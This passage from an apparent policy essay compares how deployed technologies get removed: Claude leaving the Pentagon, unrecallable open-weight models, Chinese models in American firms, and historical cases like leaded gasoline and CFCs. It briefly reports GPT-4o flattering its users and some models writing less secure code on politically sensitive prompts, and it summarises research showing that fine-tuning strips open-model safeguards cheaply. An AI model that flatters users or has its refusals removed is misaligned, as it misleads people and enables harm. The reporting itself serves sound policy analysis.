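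| People familiar with the dispute, February | At least 3 months to regain such a powerful tool on classified networks, and possibly 12 or more to replace the capability |
| President Trump, February 27 | 6 months to phase Claude out |
| Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, March | 12 to 18 months to certify a new system in place of an existing one |
| Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, March 17 | More than a month just to start moving off the tools used in Iran |

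The Pentagon's first step was to sign contracts with other companies. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work hours after Trump's order, though Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI later had to amend the terms. Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that on May 1 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their systems on classified networks. It was still testing the replacements in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

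On September 10 Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved, that the rest would follow by the end of the month, and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). How he measured the 90% is not public, and outsiders cannot check the date for Maven. On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story that Prensa Libre also ran as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon had missed its original target of the end of August because Claude was built into several systems, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

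So Saunders's estimate was too long, at least for the systems that mattered most. He may still have been right about the amount of work. Suppose 40 military programs use Claude, and a testing team needs two weeks to clear a new model for each. One team would take 80 weeks, or about 18 months. Three teams would take 27 weeks, or about six months, but the Pentagon would still pay for 80 weeks of work. Collingridge's corrigibility covers both speed and cost, but much more public information is available about speed. Saunders called the cost "substantial", but nobody has published a total.

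The work itself may have taken less than the full seven months. Circlo, a news site, reported in the spring that some agencies were deliberately going slowly because they expected a settlement.

Parameter reports that, in the meantime, staff went back to handling some data by hand in Excel, and software developers were frustrated to lose Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. How long this lasted is not public.

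The government also remained interested in Anthropic's models while it was removing them. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners access to a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it that month. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The government could answer that a tool for finding software flaws is less risky than one inside a targeting system, but it gave her no evidence explaining the difference. It is also not publicly known whether the agency still uses Mythos.

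### The model and what surrounds it

The evidence that switching models is easy mostly concerns the model itself, while the evidence that it is hard mostly concerns everything an organization has attached to the model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes far longer.

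Other companies' models could apparently match Claude. In February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted an official as saying that other companies were "just behind" on specialized government work. By September, Michael was saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had an interest in saying so, and he was probably comparing new models with a Claude that the Pentagon had stopped upgrading. But nobody has reported that a mission failed because it lacked Claude, and since several companies release stronger models every few months, a gap in quality is unlikely to last.

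**Clearance** was a bigger obstacle. In February 2026, a competitor with an equally good model could not have replaced Claude on a classified network without clearance, and Anthropic's vetting had taken 18 months. This entrenchment comes from rules, like the American design criteria that favored water-cooled reactors. The Pentagon could reduce it alone, because it decides whom to clear and how fast. It had agreements with seven companies nine weeks after Trump's order.

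Connected software took more work. People familiar with the dispute said that operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into a model, according to *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*. Many contractors had also used Claude to write programs that run without it, and Parameter reports that Palantir used Claude Code to build Maven. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had no clear guidance on such work. A contractor could comply by changing suppliers if the ban covered only the model, but might have to rebuild its product if the ban also covered everything the model had helped to write.

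Testing is harder to classify. A new model may interpret the same instruction differently, so someone has to try it on realistic tasks and compare its answers with those of the old model and of people. This is slow, but the Pentagon would have had to do much of it anyway for the next version of Claude, so only the additional testing results from leaving Anthropic.

An official who spoke to Vincent anonymously said that, using Claude on a computer at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government platform, which did not allow staff to build agents (programs in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself) or connect a model to their email. Putting Claude back on that platform would not have restored the lost hours. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that staff who switch models can lose more from a poorer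 setup than from a poorer model.

Software developers, who face fewer of these obstacles, move between models easily. Andrey Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to many companies' models through one connection. New models gained users fast and leveled off within weeks, and many apps used several models at once. Some new models mainly drew customers from rivals, while others mainly brought in new use, which suggests that developers do not treat all models as interchangeable. People who choose OpenRouter want to be able to switch, so they probably switch more readily than most. Their experience is a good guide to how hard switching is for an organization that has prepared for it, but the Pentagon had not prepared.

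The Pentagon now wants several models on its networks. Michael called relying on one a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because any supplier can fall behind. In Collingridge's terms, having several keeps options open, and it should make the next removal quicker. It also adds to the continual testing that Croy warned about. If each supplier releases a new model every three months, a military with four suppliers has sixteen models a year to test, instead of the four it would have with one supplier.

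## Open-weight models: copies that cannot be recalled

The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude, but it could order its staff and contractors to comply. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no such authority over the people who download them, and usually doesn't know who they are. A company can offer a hosted model first and publish the weights later, but once the weights are out, it cannot restrict the model to hosted access again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as one of the defining features of managing risk from open-weight models.

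### What a developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two of OpenAI's models. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published in August 2025, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could have deleted the files from its own page, making the model harder to find, but existing copies would have kept working.

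The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version or see how people use the model. A company that hosts a model can notice abuse, close an account and screen requests with a separate filter, but someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave the filter out. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Casper and colleagues report that even the best defenses against such retraining have lasted only several hundred training steps when outside testers attacked them.

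Publishing a model's weights makes mistakes easier to find but harder to correct. Outside researchers can examine the model directly and find faults that its developer missed or kept quiet about. They can also repair their own copies, but no one can repair all the copies in circulation.

In 2022 the German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of nearly 6 billion links to images on the web, with captions, which developers used to train image generators. In December 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the list down, but people had been downloading it for more than a year. In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version, which anyone with the old list could use to clean their own copy if they chose to. Around the same time the company Runway deleted its page for Stable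 Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Runway gave no public reason, and other users put copies of the model back on the site.

### Chinese models in American companies

In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. This remark was the main reason two US House committees opened an inquiry the following April, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published their findings on November 20, 2026. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warned that American businesses were becoming dependent on Chinese AI.

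The committees studied three companies, whose answers appear in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) and in an article by Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*:

| Company | What it runs | How hard it would be to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customized Qwen models, which handle about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day and summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls | No published estimate |
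| DoorDash | 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run | Up to six months for one model built into a larger system; almost no time for most other uses |
| Anysphere, maker of the programming tool Cursor | Composer 2, its main model, built on Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI | "Plans to explore" a phase-out, with no decision or timetable |

The three companies are too few to represent the whole economy, and the committees called them illustrative. Chinese models also made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

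Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported the chairmen's warning that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In their foreword, the chairmen give those figures for removing network equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion program to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen expect AI to follow the same pattern and warn of "another costly rip and replace effort", but they write that replacing the models themselves "can take months of work".

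The evidence also supports an estimate of months. DoorDash's upper estimate for replacing a deeply embedded model was six months, close to the time the Pentagon needed for Claude. These months could still add up to years along a chain of suppliers. Suppose an insurer buys claims software from a vendor, and the vendor uses a translation tool that another firm built on Qwen. If the toolmaker takes six months to replace the model, and the vendor and then the insurer each take three months to test the result, the insurer waits a year. It waits longer if nobody in the chain knows at first that the tool uses Qwen. Such a delay is plausible, but the committees' case studies don't include an example.

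The committees have better evidence that Chinese models are hard to detect in products. The public learned that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model only because an independent developer recognized it. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so spending records would not show how much they use the models. Unlike a Huawei antenna, which an inspector can see on a mast, a model can pass through several products under different names.

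The most useful of the chairmen's 12 recommendations is probably an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. It would be easy to start while use is still spreading, and it would help with a faulty model from any country. The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They want a national effort to build American open-weight models as well. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a similar bill, moving through Congress in September, that was meant to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

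Airbnb declined to comment to CNBC, and DoorDash and Cursor did not respond. The companies did tell the committees that they had practical reasons for their choice. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that doing so substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Their remaining concerns include how the models behave. They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

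Companies with a commercial interest in the outcome had argued against restrictions before the report came out. In July, nearly 200 American startups warned that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic, according to *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026). Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta then sent letters warning that premature regulation of open models would stifle competition and push innovation abroad, according to *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

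DoorDash said it could drop most of its Chinese models almost at once. The startups' warning could still be true, because a switch can be quick and still expensive. A startup that spends $20,000 a month running an open model might be able to move to a hosted one in a week, but if the hosted model costs $100,000 a month, the startup may not survive the year. In that case, the main switching cost is the higher price of the substitute, not the engineering work. This kind of dependence would shrink quickly if an American developer published a model that was as good and as cheap to run.

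### Permanent files and passing models

The permanence of copies makes businesses less dependent on developers in one respect. The chairmen point out that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Neither change would disable a copy that a company already has. A business satisfied with its current model can keep running it for years, and depends on the developer only if it needs the next version.

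A copy can also last indefinitely without anyone depending on it. Open-weight models improve so fast that most are soon out of date. When the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it reported a score of 28.3 on Terminal Bench 3.0, compared with 4.6 for GLM-5.2 (KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026)). Few developers starting a new project would choose GLM-5.2.

Suppose a model's share of all AI use halves every six months, while total use doubles every year. After three years, its share has fallen to 1/64 of the original and total use has grown eightfold, so people use the model one eighth as much as they did at first, although every copy still works. Little entrenchment would remain, because most of the products built around the model would now use newer models.

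These rates are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. Download counts measure how often people fetch a file, not how long they run it, and no one can monitor private copies. Some old models probably last much longer than the example suggests. A company has little reason to replace a model that summarizes support calls well enough, just as owners kept their CFC refrigerators running after factories had stopped using CFCs. Old models also remain in use as the basis for newer ones. Kimi K2.5 could disappear from every ranking while programmers went on using Composer 2, which was built on it.

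Obsolescence does less to prevent misuse. A business wants the best model for its money, but someone with a harmful purpose needs only one that is good enough, and such a model stays just as dangerous as it ages unless defenses improve. Software defenses can improve fairly quickly, because engineers can use newer models to find and fix flaws. Other defenses, such as screening orders for dangerous biological material, depend on laws and suppliers and may take much longer.

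### Reasons to publish

Supporters of open weights accept that publication is permanent and argue that the benefits are worth it. One benefit is outside research, since some work on how models function internally requires direct access to the weights, which hosted services don't give. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time.

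Open weights also let hospitals, banks and others keep sensitive data on their own machines, and they help smaller firms compete with the few companies that can afford to train a leading model. They protect users from losing access to a model, too. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) mentions that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models. A foreign company that had built its product on one of those models would have lost access at once. A government order to the developer could not have switched off a model the company had already downloaded.

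Another argument concerns marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what is already available. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on knowledge relevant to biological threats. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model. But other open-weight models already did about as well, so by this argument publishing it added little risk.

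The argument is sound for a single release but weaker for a series. If each new model is 5% riskier than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little. After twelve releases, the risk is about 1.8 times (1.05¹²) what it was. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each model.

### Releasing in stages

Developers can use a staged release, giving a model first to a few vetted testers, then offering it as a hosted service, and publishing the weights last. This lets them learn from its use while they can still change or withdraw it. But a hosted trial shows only what people do with the unmodified model, so developers also need to try removing its safeguards themselves. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported such a test before release.

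GLM-5.3 is the best-documented recent attempt at staged release. Z.ai announced the model on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Trusted partners tested it before Z.ai published the weights on August 28. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, said they knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of staged release in practice, although Z.ai helped to write their framework.

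The two weeks did not produce durable safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the House committees also reported that the model's refusal rate could be cut from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. A longer delay might not have helped much, since no developer yet knows how to make safeguards that survive determined retraining.

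Delay can still give defenders time. Anthropic's selected partners used Mythos Preview, a hosted model with similar skills, to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues argue that limiting access this way gave defenders a head start of about five months before GLM-5.3 was released. The number of vulnerabilities fixed matters more than the number found, however. The head start ended when another company published GLM-5.3's weights, which Anthropic could not prevent. GLM-5.3 may now help defenders too, particularly those who could not get access to Mythos Preview.

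Developers can build in a lasting safeguard by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. A user who wants that knowledge then has to supply it. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Models trained this way resist retraining much better than models whose developers tried to remove the knowledge afterwards. But a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Filtering may also work poorly for computer security, because repairing a flaw requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting it.

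## What made these technologies easy or hard to change

Americans kept burning leaded gasoline for more than sixty years after the first official warning about it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o less than ten months after its staff noticed that an update had made the model flatter people. The table compares all seven cases. The dates for lead are for the United States and leave out the short-lived city and state bans of 1924.

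| Technology | First credible warning | First binding control | End of main use | Substitute | Producers | Life of installed base | Visibility of harm | Who bears the cost of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | 1922 | 1973 | 1986 | Alcohol blends from 1921, probably dearer | One additive seller at first, later a few | Cars, about 8 years | Low: slow and widely spread | Refiners, motorists |
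| CFCs | 1974 | 1978 (US spray cans), 1987 (treaty) | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere | At once for spray cans, 1990s for most other uses | A couple of dozen | Refrigerators, 10 to 20 years; foam, longer | Low until 1985, then high | Manufacturers, equipment owners, some patients |
| Light-water reactors | No agreed warning against the design | 1971 (design criteria that favored it) | Still in use | Gas-cooled and heavy-water designs, 1950s | Two main American makers | Decades | High for accidents, low for excess cost | Utilities and their customers |
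| Social media ranking | 2018 | 2023 (EU) | Still in use | Chronological feeds, from the start | A few companies | Code, days; habits, years | Low and disputed | Platforms, in lost engagement |
| GPT-4o | April 2025 | None; OpenAI acted alone | February 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | One | Months | High for flattery, low for dependence | Attached users |
| Claude at the Pentagon | No harm shown | February 2026 | About October 2026 | Rival models, cleared by May 2026 | One | Months | None shown | The Pentagon and its contractors |
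| Open-weight models | 2023 (an image dataset) | None that reaches existing copies | Still in use | Newer open models, or dearer hosted ones | Dozens | Copies, indefinite; use, often much shorter | Low: hidden inside products | Businesses that built on them |

Only leaded gasoline, CFCs and GPT-4o have complete histories in the table, from a warning to the technology's end.

### Deciding and carrying out

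The delay includes both the time people took to decide on controls and the time they took to carry them out. For lead, 51 years passed between the warning of 1922 and the federal rule of December 1973, and another 12 before the strictest limit took effect. For CFCs, 13 years passed between the theory and the treaty, and another nine before the phase-out in rich countries. Carrying out the decision took roughly a decade in both cases, so almost all of the extra delay for lead came before the decision.

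The life of the installed base explains fairly well how long each change took once the decision was made. Removing lead took about as long as redesigning cars and waiting for the old ones to wear out. The Pentagon had to replace software and testing procedures, which took about seven months. Collingridge's account of entrenchment predicts this delay. It explains less about the time spent deciding, because a ban on lead would have been cheap in 1925 and officials still chose not to impose one.

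Whether a deployed technology gets changed seems to depend on whether the people who would lose from the change can block it. Facebook's managers could block changes to the feed, and tended to do so when a change would reduce engagement. OpenAI's managers decided what happened to GPT-4o, but users attached to it bore most of the loss. General Motors defended leaded gasoline while profiting from it, then turned against it when lead threatened the company's catalytic converters. DuPont fits this pattern less well because it gave up its own CFC business in 1988, though it could hope to sell the replacements.

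The number of producers doesn't predict how long control is delayed. One company sold the lead additive in 1925 and about two dozen later made CFCs, yet lead took four times as long to control. A rule is easier to enforce on a few producers, but they can also organize against it more easily, and the lead companies were few enough to control nearly all the research. When there are many producers and copying is free, as with open-weight models, rules become hard to enforce.

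For both CFCs and leaded fuel, the use that changed early had a substitute ready, and the use that lagged did not. American manufacturers stopped using CFCs in most spray cans about thirty years before they stopped using them in asthma inhalers, and small aircraft still burn leaded fuel decades after most cars stopped. Comparing uses of the same product gives better evidence than comparing whole cases, because the chemical and the country stay the same. Comparing only whole cases makes substitutes look unimportant, since alternatives to lead and to ranked feeds existed from the beginning.

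The uses that were slow to change also needed a regulator to approve each replacement, because inhalers and aircraft fuel can kill people if they fail. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of lacking a substitute from the effect of waiting for one to be approved. The Pentagon's experience suggests that approval matters even when there are substitutes, since rival models existed in February 2026 but most lacked clearance for classified networks.

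Visible harm also brought faster decisions. Cities banned leaded gasoline within weeks of the deaths at the Bayway refinery, and governments signed the CFC treaty two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. But the most visible harm may not be the main danger. The Bayway deaths drew attention to factory workers, and a committee could then reassure everyone else by finding that garage workers were in good health.

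### How little seven cases can prove

Suppose someone sorts the seven cases into quick and slow and then looks for a yes-or-no factor that explains the difference. If a factor is irrelevant, its answers are like seven coin tosses, with 2⁷ = 128 equally likely patterns. One pattern matches the sorting exactly and seven miss it by a single case. A factor that gets everything backwards would look just as interesting, which doubles the count to 16 patterns out of 128, or one in eight. The table has five possible explanations (substitutes, producers, installed base, visibility and cost). The chance that at least one of them would sort six or more cases correctly by luck is

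1 − (7/8)⁵ ≈ 49%.

A pattern that holds in six of seven cases is weak evidence, and even weaker if the researcher chose the factors after reading the histories.

These cases are also not a random sample. People remember entrenched failures more readily than quiet corrections. For example, if 100 technologies each develop a serious fault, their makers might fix 90 within a few years while the other ten become entrenched. If historians then write about eight of the entrenched technologies and four of the corrected ones, two thirds of the published cases will show entrenchment, although the true rate is one in ten. Even among the seven cases here, Facebook's decision to set the angry emoji's weight to zero became public only because a former employee disclosed the company's documents.

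These histories also leave out false alarms. The warnings about lead and CFCs turned out to be right, so anyone who studies only those two will conclude that governments should have listened sooner. A fair sample would include warnings that officials rightly ignored and restrictions that protected nobody. Without such cases, the histories can show how delay happens, but not how often early control would be worthwhile.

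### Knowledge and control as separate conditions

Both horns of Collingridge's dilemma depend on a technology's age. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson argues that knowledge and control vary separately from case to case. Knowledge means knowing what the risks are and what causes them. Control combines technical means, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. Strength in one can make up for weakness in the other, and Parson finds three kinds of risk that societies have managed fairly well:

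- **New technologies with familiar ways of doing harm.** A factory process may be new, but if it gives off a known pollutant, regulators already understand the danger. Innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Rules still tend to arrive late, and their supporters often lose the first round or two.
- **Systems with precaution built in.** Knowledge is weak, because nobody can fully calculate how a complex system might fail, but control is strong. Besides reactors, Parson includes civil aviation and large electrical grids.
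- **Dangers from scientific research itself.** Knowledge is at its weakest here, because researchers are disturbing nature in ways nobody has tried. Control is at its strongest, because public agencies fund much of the work and the researchers know one another.

He contrasts these with three kinds that have gone badly:

- **Newly discovered ways of doing harm.** Scientists find that a product already in wide use is dangerous in a way nobody suspected, as with car exhaust and smog.
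- **Harms that depend on how people respond.** The effect of smartphones on teenagers depends on what the teenagers do with them. Control has to shift from the product to people's behavior, which is harder to police and raises questions of liberty.
- **Poorly defined technologies.** A single name such as "nanotechnology" or "artificial intelligence" covers many different activities, so a rule can easily be too broad, too narrow or simple to evade.

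Parson does not offer these groups as a strict classification, and several of the seven cases don't fit them well. Placing nuclear power among the systems with built-in precaution fits its safety record but leaves out the choice of reactor design. He puts CFCs among the newly discovered harms, a group he says governments handled slowly and with much conflict, yet CFCs are the closest to a success of the seven cases.

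Leaded gasoline, which Parson does not classify, is harder to place. Lead was a known poison and exhaust an obvious way to spread it, so it seems to belong with the familiar harms that societies manage well, yet it took the longest of all to control. Lead would fit the theory if Parson's newly discovered harms include known poisons that turn out to be dangerous at levels people had thought safe, as Needleman's study of children's teeth found. But in 1925 nobody could have said which group lead belonged to, so the scheme would have done little to help predict the delay.

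The harms of social media ranking depend on how people respond to it, and Parson gives social media as an example of this kind of harm. But ranking is easier to control than he suggests such harms are, because a few companies write the formulas and can change them without policing anyone's behavior. GPT-4o's harms also depend on people's responses, and the model was even easier to control because one company could withdraw it from everyone.

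He lists artificial intelligence among the poorly defined technologies. Although the order against Claude named only one supplier, contractors could not tell whether it covered programs that Claude had helped them write. In other respects, Claude hardly fits a scheme about risk, because the dispute was over the terms of a contract.

Society knows little about the effects of open-weight models and has little control over them, so they are the most worrying case by Parson's criteria. He discusses a similar problem with gene-editing kits, which hobbyists could buy for about $200. When a capability spreads that widely, he thinks society can either intervene earlier, in research and distribution, or "give up, ride the wave, and assume it will all be fine".

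The AI cases support Collingridge's main point better than they support his groups. Nobody knew much about the long-term effects of GPT-4o, of Claude in a targeting system or of a downloadable model, but how far each could be controlled depended on who held the weights. GPT-4o was rolled back in about a day, while the downloadable model could not be recalled at all.

### A pause without evidence of harm

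Molecular biologists in the 1970s acted before any product existed that could become entrenched. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms and put this recombinant DNA into bacteria that would copy it. Some of them feared creating a germ that could spread outside the laboratory. Nobody had fallen ill, and experts disagreed about whether the danger was real.

On July 26, 1974, Paul Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues to stop two types of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one would give bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have. The other would link genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everybody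 observed the voluntary pause.

The following February about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers taking part and 16 journalists watching. They agreed, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict rules. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that required experiments with greater suspected risks to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. The guidelines also prohibited deliberately releasing the new organisms into the environment, but they did not bind researchers funded from elsewhere.

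The NIH then loosened the rules as experience accumulated, but this took effort too. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, who was the NIH's director during the revision, recalls the "long struggle" to revise them, which ended in December 1978. For later changes, an advisory committee discussed each proposal and any public comments in open session, and the director made the final decision (Congressional Research Service, 1982). In December 1978 the committee gained 14 members, six of whom were not biologists. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the laboratory requirements for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a bacterial strain that about 80% of all the studies used.

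Over the next two decades researchers did millions of these experiments, and nobody documented any harm to public health. If three million equally risky experiments pass without an accident, we can be 95% confident that the risk of each is below one in a million. (This follows from the statistical rule of three, which puts the upper limit at 3/*n* after *n* trials without an accident.) The experiments were not all alike, but the early fears now look greatly exaggerated.

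This doesn't settle whether the scientists at Asilomar decided well. If the evidence of 1975 had implied a one in 20 chance of catastrophe, going ahead would have been reckless, yet 19 times out of 20 the people responsible would have looked wise afterwards. Parson says one can read the episode as responsible management, or as "taking a perilous step and simply being lucky". He suspects that when knowledge is weak enough, a risk assessment may be more a ritual than a reason for going ahead.

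The procedure deserves more credit than the outcome. In Collingridge's terms the rules were corrigible, because the NIH could have tightened them as well as relaxed them. The scientists also chose to delay their own experiments, which counts against the idea that people block any change that would burden them. But the delay was short for most of them, and no company yet depended on the method. Genentech, the first well-known firm built on it, opened in 1976. The episode shows that a pause can work before entrenchment in a small field that depends on public money, but it is much weaker evidence about a product with millions of users.

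### Research on phase-outs

Scholars have studied how technologies arise far more than how they disappear. Koretsky and Stegmaier call this an "innovation bias" in *Technologies in Decline*, a 2023 volume they co-edited. This bias makes past corrections even easier to forget, because people who study successful new products have little reason to record what those products replaced. But research on deliberate phase-outs is growing. A review in the same volume by Adrian Rinscheid, Gregory Trencher and Daniel Rosenbloom found 868 papers from the past half century on phase-outs related to the climate, the environment or sustainability.

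A technology declines when people use it less, for whatever reason, while a phase-out is a decision to end its use. Coal power in Britain shows how the two can combine. Coal supplied about 40% of the country's electricity in 2012. By 2015, a carbon tax and competition from gas and wind had already made many coal plants unprofitable. That year the government proposed closing the last of them by 2025, and the final one shut in September 2024. The deadline discouraged owners from investing in coal again, but it was probably only part of the reason the plants closed.

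Germany still had large coal mines next to its power stations, and whole regions depended on them. Its 2020 law allowed coal power until 2038 and promised two companies €4.35 billion in compensation. The comparison suggests that governments can buy agreement from people who would otherwise block a change, but that this makes the exit slower and more expensive. The CFC treaty's fund for poorer countries worked similarly.

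In an earlier study of the long decline of British coal mining, Turnheim and Frank Geels described how managers in a declining industry tend to deny the problem, then try small improvements, and only later lose faith in the business and move into others. DuPont followed a similar path much more quickly, first dismissing calls for deep cuts in CFCs and later leaving the market. If the pattern is general, a phase-out becomes easier once the incumbents have something else to sell.

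A phase-out also rarely removes every use. Lead remains in aviation fuel and CFCs in old foam, so some uses can continue long after a single end date like those in the table.

### Two school systems withdraw student AI

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted generative AI for many of their students. New York City announced a one-year moratorium for children up to eighth grade. It covers nearly 600,000 students, or two thirds of the total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Los Angeles blocked generative AI tools on district-owned laptops and tablets for all of its estimated 378,000 students.

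Both districts had restricted AI before. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, reports that Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and New York followed in January. By May 2023, New York's chancellor wanted to "embrace" the chatbot, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. K-12 Dive reported that, before the latest change, Los Angeles let students aged 13 or over use approved tools once they had completed a digital citizenship course.

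Blocking the obvious tools was easy. Dale explains in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that Los Angeles uses filtering software to stop students from opening any site or app it classifies as an AI tool. Administrators imposed the block on their own authority. School board members learned of it at a committee meeting, where parents who had come to demand a moratorium also learned that one was already in effect.

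Much AI use continued. Teachers in both cities may still use AI to prepare lessons. In New York, *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* exempts assistive technology for students with disabilities and keeps other necessary tools available to them and to students learning English. The city also allows five supervised pilot programs in its high schools, for up to 50,000 students. One of them, a reading and writing tool called Quill, takes 15 minutes a week. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reported that the Los Angeles district had no policy yet on students' own devices. The filter works on those devices only if a student logs in with a school account, so students can still do homework with a chatbot on a phone.

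AI is harder to remove when it is built into other products. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, Education Week, 2026) quotes Victor Lee of Stanford, who doubts that a school can turn generative AI off like a light switch. Generative AI is now part of presentation software, translation apps and Google Search. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns for caution, says the claim that this makes bans pointless is "a lazy argument". She has a point, since a district can block a chatbot that writes essays even if it can't remove every AI feature from a slide designer.

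Google Search became the main test. Early in November Google said that it would turn off its search tools by default in schools, and that administrators who turned search back on would have to accept its AI features. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a Google vice president who called search and its AI features "deeply integrated". Yet by November 16 Los Angeles had removed the AI summaries from search results on its devices, apparently with another company's software, and Fairfax County in Virginia reportedly wrote its own tool to do the same. Hiding the summaries does not take AI out of the search engine, but it shows that students can use search without seeing them. Part of the difficulty of switching therefore comes from Google's terms, not from the technology. *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*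 (Merod, 2026) reports that Kelly Gonez, a Los Angeles board member, accused the company of trying to "hold school districts hostage".

In January 2023, a school district could keep most generative AI off its computers by blocking one website. Less than four years later, trying to do the same brought Los Angeles into a dispute with Google, which supplies the country's most widely used student laptops and the software many schools use for documents and homework. Some districts are considering dropping all Google products, which would be a far bigger change than either moratorium.

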